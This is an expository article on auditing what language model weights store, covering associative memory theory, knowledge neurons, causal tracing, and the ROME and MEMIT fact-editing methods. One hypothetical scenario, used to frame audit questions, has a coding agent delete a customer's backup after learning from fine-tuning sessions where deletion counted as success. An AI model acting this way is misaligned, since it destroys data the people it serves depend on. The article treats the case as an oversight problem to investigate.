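# Recovering and auditing what a model's weights have stored

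## What a model stores and how memories are recalled

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights on one example after another. Afterwards they hold what the examples left behind, including grammar, facts, habits of answering and sometimes a passage of text word for word. Stored experience is the general name for all of this, including what a system learns from practice exercises or from its own work in use. Large language models, the systems that write text and code, have billions of weights, and none of them is labelled. An overseer who wants to know what such a model has learned therefore has to find a way to retrieve it. The theory of retrieval from this kind of store is older than language models, and much of it began as an attempt to explain memory in the brain.

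### Weights, training and where the changes go

A training step gives the model an example, such as the opening of a sentence, and compares its prediction of the next word with the real one. A single number, the loss L, measures the error. Calculus then supplies the gradient: for each weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if w changed a little. The step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss,

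w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. A large model goes through this over trillions of words.

When a layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W, training on one example changes W by −η δxᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the vector of error derivatives at the layer's output. The term δxᵀ is an outer product, a matrix in which each entry is one number from δ times one number from x. A trained matrix is therefore its random starting values plus a very long sum of outer products, although common optimisers rescale the steps, which complicates the sum. A single example can change almost every entry of W. Its contribution also depends on the examples that came before it, because δ depends on the weights at that point in training.

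Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, such as a company's support conversations. The weight difference is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, and it contains everything that fine-tuning changed. An adapter keeps this change separate from the original weights throughout training. In LoRA, the common low-rank form, training leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to W to get W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 131,072, less than one per cent as many, and fits in a small separate file.

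Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, each position in the text produces a query, compares it with keys from the earlier positions, and takes in a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats both kinds of layer as memories that last for different lengths of time. Attention holds the current text in a cache that is discarded when the computation ends, while the feed-forward layers, whose two matrices the paper interprets as keys and values, hold what training has compressed into them. For example, a stranger's name in the user's message is held in the cache, while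 a celebrity's name is stored in the weights. This division is not exact, because attention layers also have trained weights that persist after the computation ends.

### Events, facts and skills

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) takes its main division from the psychologist Endel Tulving. Episodic memory is memory of a particular event in which a person took part, such as a trip to Paris some years ago. Semantic memory is memory of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It includes some facts about oneself, since people can name the city where they were born without remembering their birth. Procedural memory covers skills, such as riding a bicycle.

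Tulving described episodic recall as a kind of "mental time travel" that involves conscious experience, and it is doubtful whether any machine could have it in that sense. DeChant uses a less demanding definition from animal research, under which an episodic memory combines what happened, when and where. Scrub jays seem to have such memories, since they behave as if they remembered which food they hid, where, and how long ago. This definition is enough for an audit (an examination to establish what a model has learned, has done or is disposed to do), because the auditor can find out whether a record of the event exists and is accurate without settling whether the model has conscious experience.

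According to DeChant, most machine learning has dealt with semantic and procedural memory without using those names. This fits how training works, since gradient steps lower the loss and the weights retain the date, source and order of examples only as far as they help prediction. A model trained on ten thousand reports of one election may reliably name the winner without storing anything that distinguishes any single report.

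A log of actions is a different sort of object. Many models now work as agents, which use tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. A separate program can record each action with its time. The resulting log lists events in order, in whatever detail the program was set to record. It contains no skills, so deleting it doesn't affect an agent that never reads it. DeChant mentions such activity logging as one proposed approach to oversight, and suggests that purpose-built episodic memories could be easier to use than a plain log.

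The weights hold the agent's skills but usually no record of events. In an ordinary deployment they do not change while the model works, so a command the agent ran on Tuesday leaves no trace in them. DeChant, who wants episodic memories in a form that users can read and detach, likewise says that an agent's memories of its own actions build up after training, whereas research on unlearning (removing an item of knowledge from a model) has targeted what training put into the weights.

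Continual learning makes that distinction less clear, because a system that makes lasting updates to itself in use stores some of its own history in its weights. What it stores is likely to resemble a habit or a fact more than an episode. The agent may become quicker to delete old files. It may even state correctly that it once deleted some, yet be unable to recall which files, when or where, much as people can name their birthplace without remembering their birth.

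Suppose that a company runs a coding agent, fine-tunes it every month on its own successful sessions, and one morning finds a customer's backup gone. An auditor may want to know:

- What has the model learned? In this case, does it tend to delete backups when disk space runs short? Tests of its behaviour bear on this, and so might a study of its weights.
- Which experience taught it? Perhaps a few sessions in last month's data, where a deletion freed some space and the session counted as a success. To answer, the auditor needs the training data and a method that links particular examples to the behaviour.
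- What did it do on the night in question? A complete log settles this. The weights, which have not changed since the last fine-tuning, cannot.

Establishing one of these does not establish the others. The tendency can be real even if a human administrator deleted this particular backup. The log can prove that the agent deleted it but contain no evidence of which training sessions were responsible. An auditor can also establish the tendency by testing and never find its origin, either because the data no longer exist or because no small group of examples produced it.

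### Recall by content

In associative recall, part of an item, or something linked to it, serves as the cue, and the memory returns the rest. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a stored reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even from the misspelling "Vannier".

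The simplest mathematical version stores pairs of vectors. In each pair a key k will serve as the cue, and a value v is the thing to recall. The memory is a single matrix, the sum of the outer products of all the pairs:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

To recall, multiply the matrix by a key. Multiplying by k₁ gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + … + v_N(k_N·k₁).

Zhong and colleagues call the first term the signal and everything after it the noise. If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the dot products in the noise are zero and recall is perfect. Otherwise, the other stored values also contribute to the answer, each in proportion to the similarity between its key and the cue.

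Two pairs are enough to show this. Let k₁ = (1, 0) with value v₁ = (1, 0), and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with value v₂ = (0, 1). Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. The matrix is

```
W = | 1.0  0.0 |
    | 0.6  0.8 |
```

Querying with k₁ returns (1, 0.6) instead of the stored value (1, 0), and querying with k₂ returns (0.6, 1). Each result includes the other memory's value multiplied by the overlap between the two keys, which is 0.6.

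The matrix also does not show that anything went wrong. Suppose that a different history had stored the value (1, 0.6) under the key (1, 0), and the value (0, 0.8) under the key (0, 1). Those keys are at right angles, so nothing leaks, and the sum of the two outer products is the same matrix. The value (1, 0.6) is therefore a faithful memory under this history but a corrupted one under the first. Even with only four numbers in the memory, an auditor who knows all of W cannot tell which history produced it.

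Adding up outer products is a cruder procedure than gradient training, which responds to the error that remains after earlier learning. Train the same small matrix on the two pairs in turn until neither leaves an error, and it arrives at

```
W = | 1.0  −0.75 |
    | 0.0   1.25 |
```

which returns (1, 0) for k₁ and (0, 1) for k₂, with no contamination. In exchange, the storage has become entangled. The top row, which produces v₁, took its second number from the need to cancel k₂, and no part of the matrix now belongs to the first pair alone. The order of training matters as well. If the matrix learns the first pair, then trains on the second pair only until that one is perfect, asking with k₁ returns (0.64, 0.6), so later learning has damaged an earlier memory that nobody meant to touch. Nor can any amount of training rescue a matrix with too many pairs. Add a third key in the same plane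 with an arbitrary value, and in general no two-by-two matrix satisfies all three.

The number of key-value pairs a memory can hold depends on the number of dimensions, d, in each key. For N pairs of random keys and values, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the ratio of noise to signal in a linear memory is about N/d, so recall is reliable only while N does not much exceed d. The nonlinear function in a simple feed-forward layer halves the noise. Attention does far better, needing only on the order of (log N)² dimensions, because it weights each stored item by the exponential of its match with the query, so a close match outweighs many weak ones. The calculation assumes that keys are independent. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so interference between related items is probably worse than these formulas suggest.

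Hopfield's network deals with mixed answers in another way. It has N neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and every neuron is connected to every other. Each stored pattern is a string of these values, one per neuron. The strength of the connection between neurons i and j is the sum, over all the patterns, of the product of their two values, so it is positive if they agree in most patterns and negative if they disagree in most. This is a form of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. It is again a sum of outer products, with each pattern serving as its own key and value.

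The network recalls a memory by updating its neurons until their states stop changing. It starts in some state, perhaps a damaged copy of a pattern. At random moments, each neuron adds up its inputs from the others and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold, or off if it doesn't. Hopfield showed that if the connections are symmetric, these updates never increase a quantity he called the energy, E = −½ Σ T_ij V_i V_j, where T_ij is the strength of a connection and V_i the state of a neuron. The network therefore settles in a local minimum of the energy. If storage has worked, the minima are the stored patterns, and a network that starts near one settles into it.

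In Hopfield's simulations with 30 neurons and five stored patterns, a starting state that differed from a stored pattern in up to five neurons reached the nearest pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. When twelve neurons differed, this fell to 20 per cent. Given an ambiguous cue that mixes 60 per cent of one stimulus with 40 per cent of another, a linear memory returns the same mixture of the two outputs, which is generally meaningless, whereas Hopfield's network will, with high probability, return the whole first output.

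That makes the output cleaner, but it also removes the hint, visible in the blend (1, 0.6), that two memories have run together. A settled network always outputs a complete pattern, which may be one that was never stored. When Hopfield started the network from random states, about 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image, in which every neuron is reversed. The mirror images are stable too, although nobody stored them. Another 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

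The network can store only a limited number of patterns, which Hopfield put at about 0.15N, where N is the number of neurons. With 100 neurons and five patterns, recall was almost always exact. With 15 patterns, about half came back with a few errors and the rest drifted to states quite unlike the originals. Exceeding the capacity makes all the memories irretrievable, including the old ones, unless the network has some way of forgetting. One way is to cap the strength of each connection, so that new patterns gradually overwrite old ones and only recent memories stay stable.

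Other researchers had proved a stricter limit, N/(2 ln N), which is a shrinking fraction of N as the network grows. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, resolved the conflict with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. The stricter limit applies to recall without errors. If a small share of wrong neurons is acceptable, the network can store up to about 0.138N patterns, at which point roughly 1.5 per cent of the neurons are wrong. Above that limit, the states that resemble stored patterns vanish abruptly. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) showed that the limit for exact recall is N/(2 ln N) if most patterns must be recalled perfectly, and half that if every pattern must be. For N = 1,000, the capacity is therefore about 138 patterns if small errors are allowed, 72 if most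 patterns must be perfect, and 36 if all must be.

These figures don't apply to a transformer, which learns by gradient descent from text that isn't random, but whether a memory counts as stored still depends on the criterion. Anyone who claims that a model "still has" or "no longer has" an item needs to state how much error they allow and how good a cue they used, because the same memory in the same weights can pass one test and fail another.

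### Recall by index

*Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two kinds of memory hardware. A conventional chip takes an address and returns the value stored there, while a content-addressable chip takes a pattern, compares it with all its stored keys at once, and reports which of them match. Index-based recall works like the conventional chip, using a separate pointer or identifier to locate the content. An auditor would much prefer an index, because they could read it from top to bottom and find entries that nobody thought to ask about.

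Teyler and DiScenna proposed the best-known index theory of memory in 1986. It concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that new episodic memories depend on. During an event, the sights, sounds and meanings involved activate many separate areas of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The hippocampus stores an index of which areas were active together. When part of the experience recurs later, it reactivates a few of these areas, which trigger the index, and the index reactivates the rest. According to the review *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory*, the original theory holds that the hippocampus stores only the locations of the cortical pieces, not their content.

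Experiments with engram neurons, the cells active when an animal first learned something, give the theory some support. Another review, *Engram neurons*, reports that silencing these cells in the hippocampus suppresses both the reactivation of their partner cells in the cortex and the recall of the memory. Old memories may come to rely on direct connections within the cortex, and *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex and Fear Memory* leaves open whether the hippocampal index for them persists or disappears.

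Some of the most direct evidence comes from black-capped chickadees, which hide seeds and remember the sites. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (Fang, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings in which each act of hiding a seed set off a sparse burst of activity in the hippocampus, a "barcode" unique to that act. Barcodes for neighbouring sites had nothing in common, and the same barcode reappeared when the bird came back for the seed, as expected of an index. But the neurons that took part in barcodes also signalled the bird's location, and the overlap between the two roles was about what chance would produce. Index and content therefore shared the same cells, which fits poorly with the view that the hippocampus holds only pointers.

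Fang and colleagues built a network model to show how this could work. Random connections among the model's neurons scramble the smooth signal for location into a pattern that differs sharply even between adjacent sites. Hebbian learning then ties that pattern to the location and to the presence of a seed. When the bird only visits a site, the model turns the random connections down, and only the location signal remains. In the model, barcodes reduce the interference between similar memories. The two-pair matrix illustrates why, since its leak came from the overlap of 0.6 between the keys. A barcode in effect replaces k₂ with a key at right angles to k₁, so recall with k₁ returns (1, 0) exactly.

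A hippocampal index of this kind helps a memory system keep its items apart, but it would still fall short of what an auditor needs. The chickadee's barcode reappears when the bird returns to the site, so retrieval still starts from a content cue, and the theory provides no list of barcodes that an outsider could read through.

In a small line of work, researchers at Oklahoma State University tried to find an index inside a Hopfield-type Hebbian network. Kak (2009), in *Single Neuron Memories and the Network's Proximity Matrix*, proposed that a single neuron could stand for a whole memory. One neuron is held at +1 or −1, and activity spreads from it to the others, nearest first. Each neuron the activity reaches takes the sign of its weighted input from the neurons already set, with zero counting as +1, and then keeps that value. The proximity matrix, a table of distances between neurons,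 determines the order, which is different for each starting neuron.

Kak worked through a network of five neurons with three stored patterns: Memory 1 is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), Memory 2 is (1, −1, −1, −1, 1) and Memory 3 is (1, 1, −1, −1, −1).

| Starting neuron | Value held there | Order of spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Memory 1 |
| 2 | +1 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | Memory 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 3, 4, 2, 1, 5 | Memory 2 |
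| 4 | −1 | 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 | Memory 2 |
| 5 | +1 | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | Memory 3 with every sign reversed |

Different neurons bring back different memories, so in a sense the network has an index. But memory 3 itself never appears, and the result depends as much on the value held at the start as on the neuron. Holding neuron 3 at +1 instead of −1 gives (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which is neither a stored pattern nor the reverse of one.

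The scheme also depends on the distances between neurons. If the distance between neurons 1 and 5 is reduced from 7 units to 2, activity from neuron 5 now runs in the order 5, 1, 2, 4, 3 and ends in Memory 1, although no connection has changed strength. The index is therefore stored partly in the proximity matrix, and someone who had only the weights could not use it.

Lingashetty (2009), in *Location of Single Neuron Memories in a Hebbian Network*, tested the method on larger networks and raised similar doubts. Since a simulated network has no anatomy, he had to invent the distances, largely from random numbers. He concluded that a model that depends so heavily on proximity needs a more sophisticated way to construct the proximity matrix, and he asked whether the matrix alone determines the order. His results also suggest that the method scales poorly. The share of neurons that retrieved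 no memory was 31 per cent in a network of 16 neurons, 41 per cent with 32, and 75 per cent with 64 (the 64-neuron network had five memories to store, the others four). With 512 and 1,024 neurons, retrieval from single neurons never outperformed the usual method. The method still requires knowing which neuron to stimulate and with what value. Lingashetty suggested using a second network to do the indexing, which moves the problem to that network.

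A follow-up, *Active Sites model for the B-Matrix Approach* (2010), starts from several neurons at once and offers three methods for deriving the order from the proximity matrix. The existence of three methods suggests that distances alone do not determine the order when activity starts from more than one neuron. The problem is worse in a transformer because the units in a feed-forward layer have no distances between them, and shuffling them along with their weights does not change what the layer computes. An index to a language model's memories would need to be based on something other than proximity.

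### Four views and four questions

Researchers hold four broad views on how to recover stored experience from a model. Some think that a stored fact has a specific location in the weights, where they can read or change it. Others think that experience is spread through the weights and that only a suitable cue will recall it. A more recent approach is to read a whole weight change at once without trying to locate anything within it. A fourth group would rather keep a system's experience in a separate store built for lookup than rely on the weights. They disagree on four questions. Can we predict what editing a fact will do from knowing where it is stored? Can an auditor trace a behaviour to the experience that taught it? When a model fails to recall something, does that show that the experience is gone? Does an audit stay valid when the weights keep changing in use?

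## The view that a stored fact has an address in the weights

The locality assumption is that each fact occupies its own small part of a model. If this were true, an auditor could read a fact there, and an engineer could correct it without affecting anything else. Most of the evidence for the assumption comes from a transformer's feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights. Researchers have found patterns that single neurons in these layers respond to, and have changed individual facts by altering one matrix.

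### Neurons as keys and values

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has two vectors of weights, a key kᵢ from the layer's first matrix and a value vᵢ from its second. For an input x, the layer computes

output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … ,

where f is a simple function that, in the basic version, replaces negative numbers with zero. The better the input matches a neuron's key, the more of that neuron's value goes into the output.

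In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) asked what the keys detect. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and sampled ten neurons per layer. They ran every opening fragment of every training sentence through the model and kept, for each neuron, the 25 fragments that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the fragments usually shared a last word, such as "substitutes". From about layer 10 upwards, they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes.

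To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a probability for every word. In the upper layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the word that followed the neuron's top fragment in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. In the first ten layers the rate was close to zero, possibly because those layers represent words in a different form.

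On this view, the weights hold a very large table in which each neuron pairs a pattern with a prediction. But the neurons rarely work alone. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's combined output favoured a word that none of its neurons favoured individually. In 60 per cent of the cases where a neuron did agree with the layer, the word was a very common one, such as "the" or "of". The test for a pattern was also lenient, since a pattern counted if it appeared in as few as three of the 25 fragments.

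### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The version they studied has 36,864 feed-forward neurons. To score a neuron, they set its activation to zero, raised it in 20 steps to its normal level w̄, and added up how strongly the probability P of the correct answer responded along the way:

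Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

This technique is called integrated gradients. A gradient measured only at the normal level could miss an important neuron, because the probability may already have levelled off there.

A neuron can score highly because it helps with grammar or a particular word in the prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore used about nine differently worded prompts for each fact. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then kept only those selected for most of the prompts. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average fell between two and five, so it does not show that four neurons are enough to store a fact.

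The interventions are better evidence. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Pairs of facts shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average when they had the same relation and 0.09 when they had different relations.

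Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the vector for the old answer from the values of a fact's neurons and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they zeroed the values of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts. For places of birth, this roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the answer, while perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1 per cent.

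These neurons affect the model's recall of the facts fairly selectively. But about 70 per cent of the correct answer's probability remained without them, so much of the support for the answer must lie elsewhere. Researchers have since applied the idea to models that also process images. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports that suppressing neurons chosen by an earlier method had little effect on other knowledge, but was also less effective at weakening the target knowledge. A small side effect can therefore mean that the neurons have little effect overall.

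### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started from whole layers instead of single neurons. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. To find which parts of the computation a factual answer depends on, they ran the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenters record its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes at each position in the text.
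2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but replace one hidden state with its copy from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues from there.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus the probability of that answer in the corrupted run. If restoring a state brings back much of the lost probability, that state carries information the answer depends on.

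Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring states just before the answer helped, as expected, since the model is about to use them. Surprisingly, restoring middle-layer states earlier in the prompt, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, also helped. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average.

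Meng and colleagues then restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the early site, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. They also restored a state while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, which suggests that the subject's name must pass through the middle feed-forward layers before the model can use it to retrieve the fact.

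They concluded that these layers take in a vector representing the subject and add the subject's properties to it, and that attention in higher layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. On this account, the address of a fact is a band of layers and a key for the subject. Some facts didn't fit, such as one about "Windows Media Player", where the decisive position was "Windows" rather than the last word.

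Tracing concerns activations, which exist only while the model processes a text, but the hypothesis is about weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis by editing the weights. Later research, however, found that tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit.

### Rewriting one fact

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory like the one in the previous section. The key k is the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, and the value is the layer's output vector, Wk. Geva and colleagues instead interpret each neuron as a separate memory.

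Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already stores, and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the least-squares fit, meaning that no other matrix brings WK closer to V in total squared error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

Write C for KKᵀ. The edited matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while returning exactly v* for the key k*. The method of Lagrange multipliers, which handles minimisation under a constraint, gives

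W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ,

where Λ is a vector still to be determined. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which nobody knows:

(W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

The last step uses the fact that C is symmetric. Requiring W′k* = v* then fixes Λ, and the full edit is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The first bracket is the correction, the desired answer minus the current one. The rest determines how much of the correction is added to the output for any key k. That factor is (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), which is 1 for k* and should be close to zero for every other key.

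Meng and colleagues find k* by running short texts that end in the subject's name through the model and averaging the activations at the name's last token. They find v* by using gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for large changes in the model's description of what the subject is. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

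The matrix C summarises which directions the existing keys occupy. The full set of keys is unknown, so ROME estimates C from 100,000 key vectors, collected by running randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and recording the activations at every token. Multiplying C by a constant leaves the edit unchanged, so only the relative sizes of its entries matter.

The two-key memory from the previous section shows what C does. Its matrix W, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), returns (1, 0.6) for k₁ = (1, 0) and (0.6, 1) for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that k₁ should now return (−1, 0). Building C from both keys gives

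```
C = | 1.36  0.48 |
    | 0.48  0.64 |
```

and C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75). The denominator is 1 and the correction is (−1, 0) − (1, 0.6) = (−2, −0.6), so the edited matrix is

```
W' = | −1.0  1.5  |
     |  0.0  1.25 |
```

The edited matrix returns (−1, 0) for k₁, as intended. For k₂ it still returns (0.6, 1), because k₂'s share of the correction is 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The formula preserves the matrix's previous output for k₂, including the contamination of 0.6.

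A third key, (0.8, −0.6), was left out of C. Its share of the correction is 1 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25, and its answer moves from (0.8, 0) to (−1.7, −0.75), so the edit disturbs this key more than the key it was meant to change. Protecting k₂ increased the third key's share, which would otherwise have been 0.8, its overlap with k₁. Adding the third key to C brings its share back to 0.8, but k₂ then moves by 0.6 of the correction, because a two-by-two matrix cannot protect both keys during this edit.

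Protection therefore covers only the keys that went into C, and in a real layer, directions that are more common in Wikipedia text get more of it. A company's coding agent may store many facts about internal tools and customers whose keys hardly resemble anything in an encyclopedia. ROME's formula would put little penalty on an edit's side effects in those directions.

### How well the edits work

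Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 questions from the zsRE benchmark. The edited model gave the desired answer 99.8 per cent of the time, with no loss of accuracy on unrelated facts. But those facts were chosen at random, and an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects. They therefore built a harder test, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Each statement comes with two rewordings, to test whether the edit generalises, and ten questions about similar subjects, such as other institutions based in Ankara, whose answers should stay the same.

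An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. For the neighbours, the true answer must stay ahead. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL, with each edit tested separately:

| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Neighbours | Overall |
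|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% | 35.6 |
| MEND, a network trained to predict edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 89.2 |

ROME is the only method here that does well in every column. Its edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, as the tracing results had suggested. Some edits carried over to unedited facts. After an edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model described Loch Lomond as part of the island's surroundings. The poor result for knowledge neurons suggests that editing the matrix as a whole works better than editing a handful of neurons.

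These scores have limits. CounterFact takes its neighbours from Wikidata, a public database of well-known entities, so it mostly tests the kind of knowledge that C was built to protect. Some edits changed more about the subject than they should have. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when prompted for Seattle's landmark.

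### Thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits interfere with each other. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, found that its performance began to decline at 32 edits. Their alternative, MEMIT, computes a single update for a whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the corrections, which are the desired values minus what the old weights return for those keys. C₀ represents the old keys. It is again an average estimated from sample text, but multiplied by a number λ, which sets how much the old associations count against the new ones. MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new associations, whereas ROME forces each new answer to be exact. In the two-key example with C₀ = C, the answer for k₁ would move only halfway, to (0, 0.3), because C₀ also protects the old association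 for k₁.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then changes layer 3 to supply one-sixth of the difference between the current state and that target, recomputes the activations, changes layer 4 to supply one-fifth of the remaining difference, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest.

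After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 98.9 per cent of the edited statements and 88.6 per cent of the rewordings. The true answer remained more probable for 73.7 per cent of the neighbours, down from 83.5 per cent before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, no better than chance. Fine-tuning matched MEMIT on the edited statements but left the model unable to write fluent text. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT's overall score was 82.0, close to its 85.8 on GPT-J.

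This is strong evidence that engineers can write to these layers on a large scale, but weaker evidence about where training put the original facts, because MEMIT spreads each change over six layers. The best settings also vary between models. The usual λ for GPT-J is 15,000, whereas *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 4,000 for a LLaMA model and edits layers 5 to 10. These numbers can't be derived from theory, so someone has to choose them for each new model.

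### How many facts such a memory can hold

Zhong and colleagues estimated that a simple matrix can store roughly d pairs for d-dimensional keys. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that it can store far more if the output only has to match the correct answer better than it matches any other answer on a fixed list, rather than reproduce the stored vector accurately. That criterion is closer to what a language model does when it picks a word.

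With random vectors for the inputs and answers, and a different answer for each input, a d × d matrix can then store a number of associations roughly proportional to d², its number of weights. For d = 1,000, that means on the order of a million associations, less a logarithmic factor, instead of a thousand. The proof uses the plain sum of outer products. A two-layer feed-forward network can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights, and Nichani and colleagues show that no method could do much better.

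These results remove one objection to the address view but create two difficulties for it. The large capacity depends on overlapping keys. Keeping every key at right angles to the others would separate the facts, but the matrix could then hold only d of them. A memory that makes full use of its weights must therefore store facts in overlapping form, which is called superposition.

The other difficulty is that a task may not determine where a model stores the facts it needs. Nichani and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the matching answer. It can reach perfect accuracy if it has either enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights for the number of facts. These proofs show what suitable weights could do but leave open which arrangement training produces in a large model, so an auditor would have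 to establish the location separately for each model.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers have stopped treating neurons as a model's natural units, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long list, hoping that each feature will correspond to one concept. A related tool, the transcoder, is trained to approximate a feed-forward layer, also using only a few features at a time. If these features were much easier to interpret than neurons, the layer's original keys and values would be poor candidates for addresses.

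Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary neurons with sparse autoencoders on a standard set of tests and found only small differences. In one test, a language model describes what activates a feature and uses the description to predict where the feature will activate in new text. For a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.71 for ordinary neurons and 0.78 for the autoencoder. An untrained transformer with random weights scored 0.68, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a feature reflects stored knowledge.

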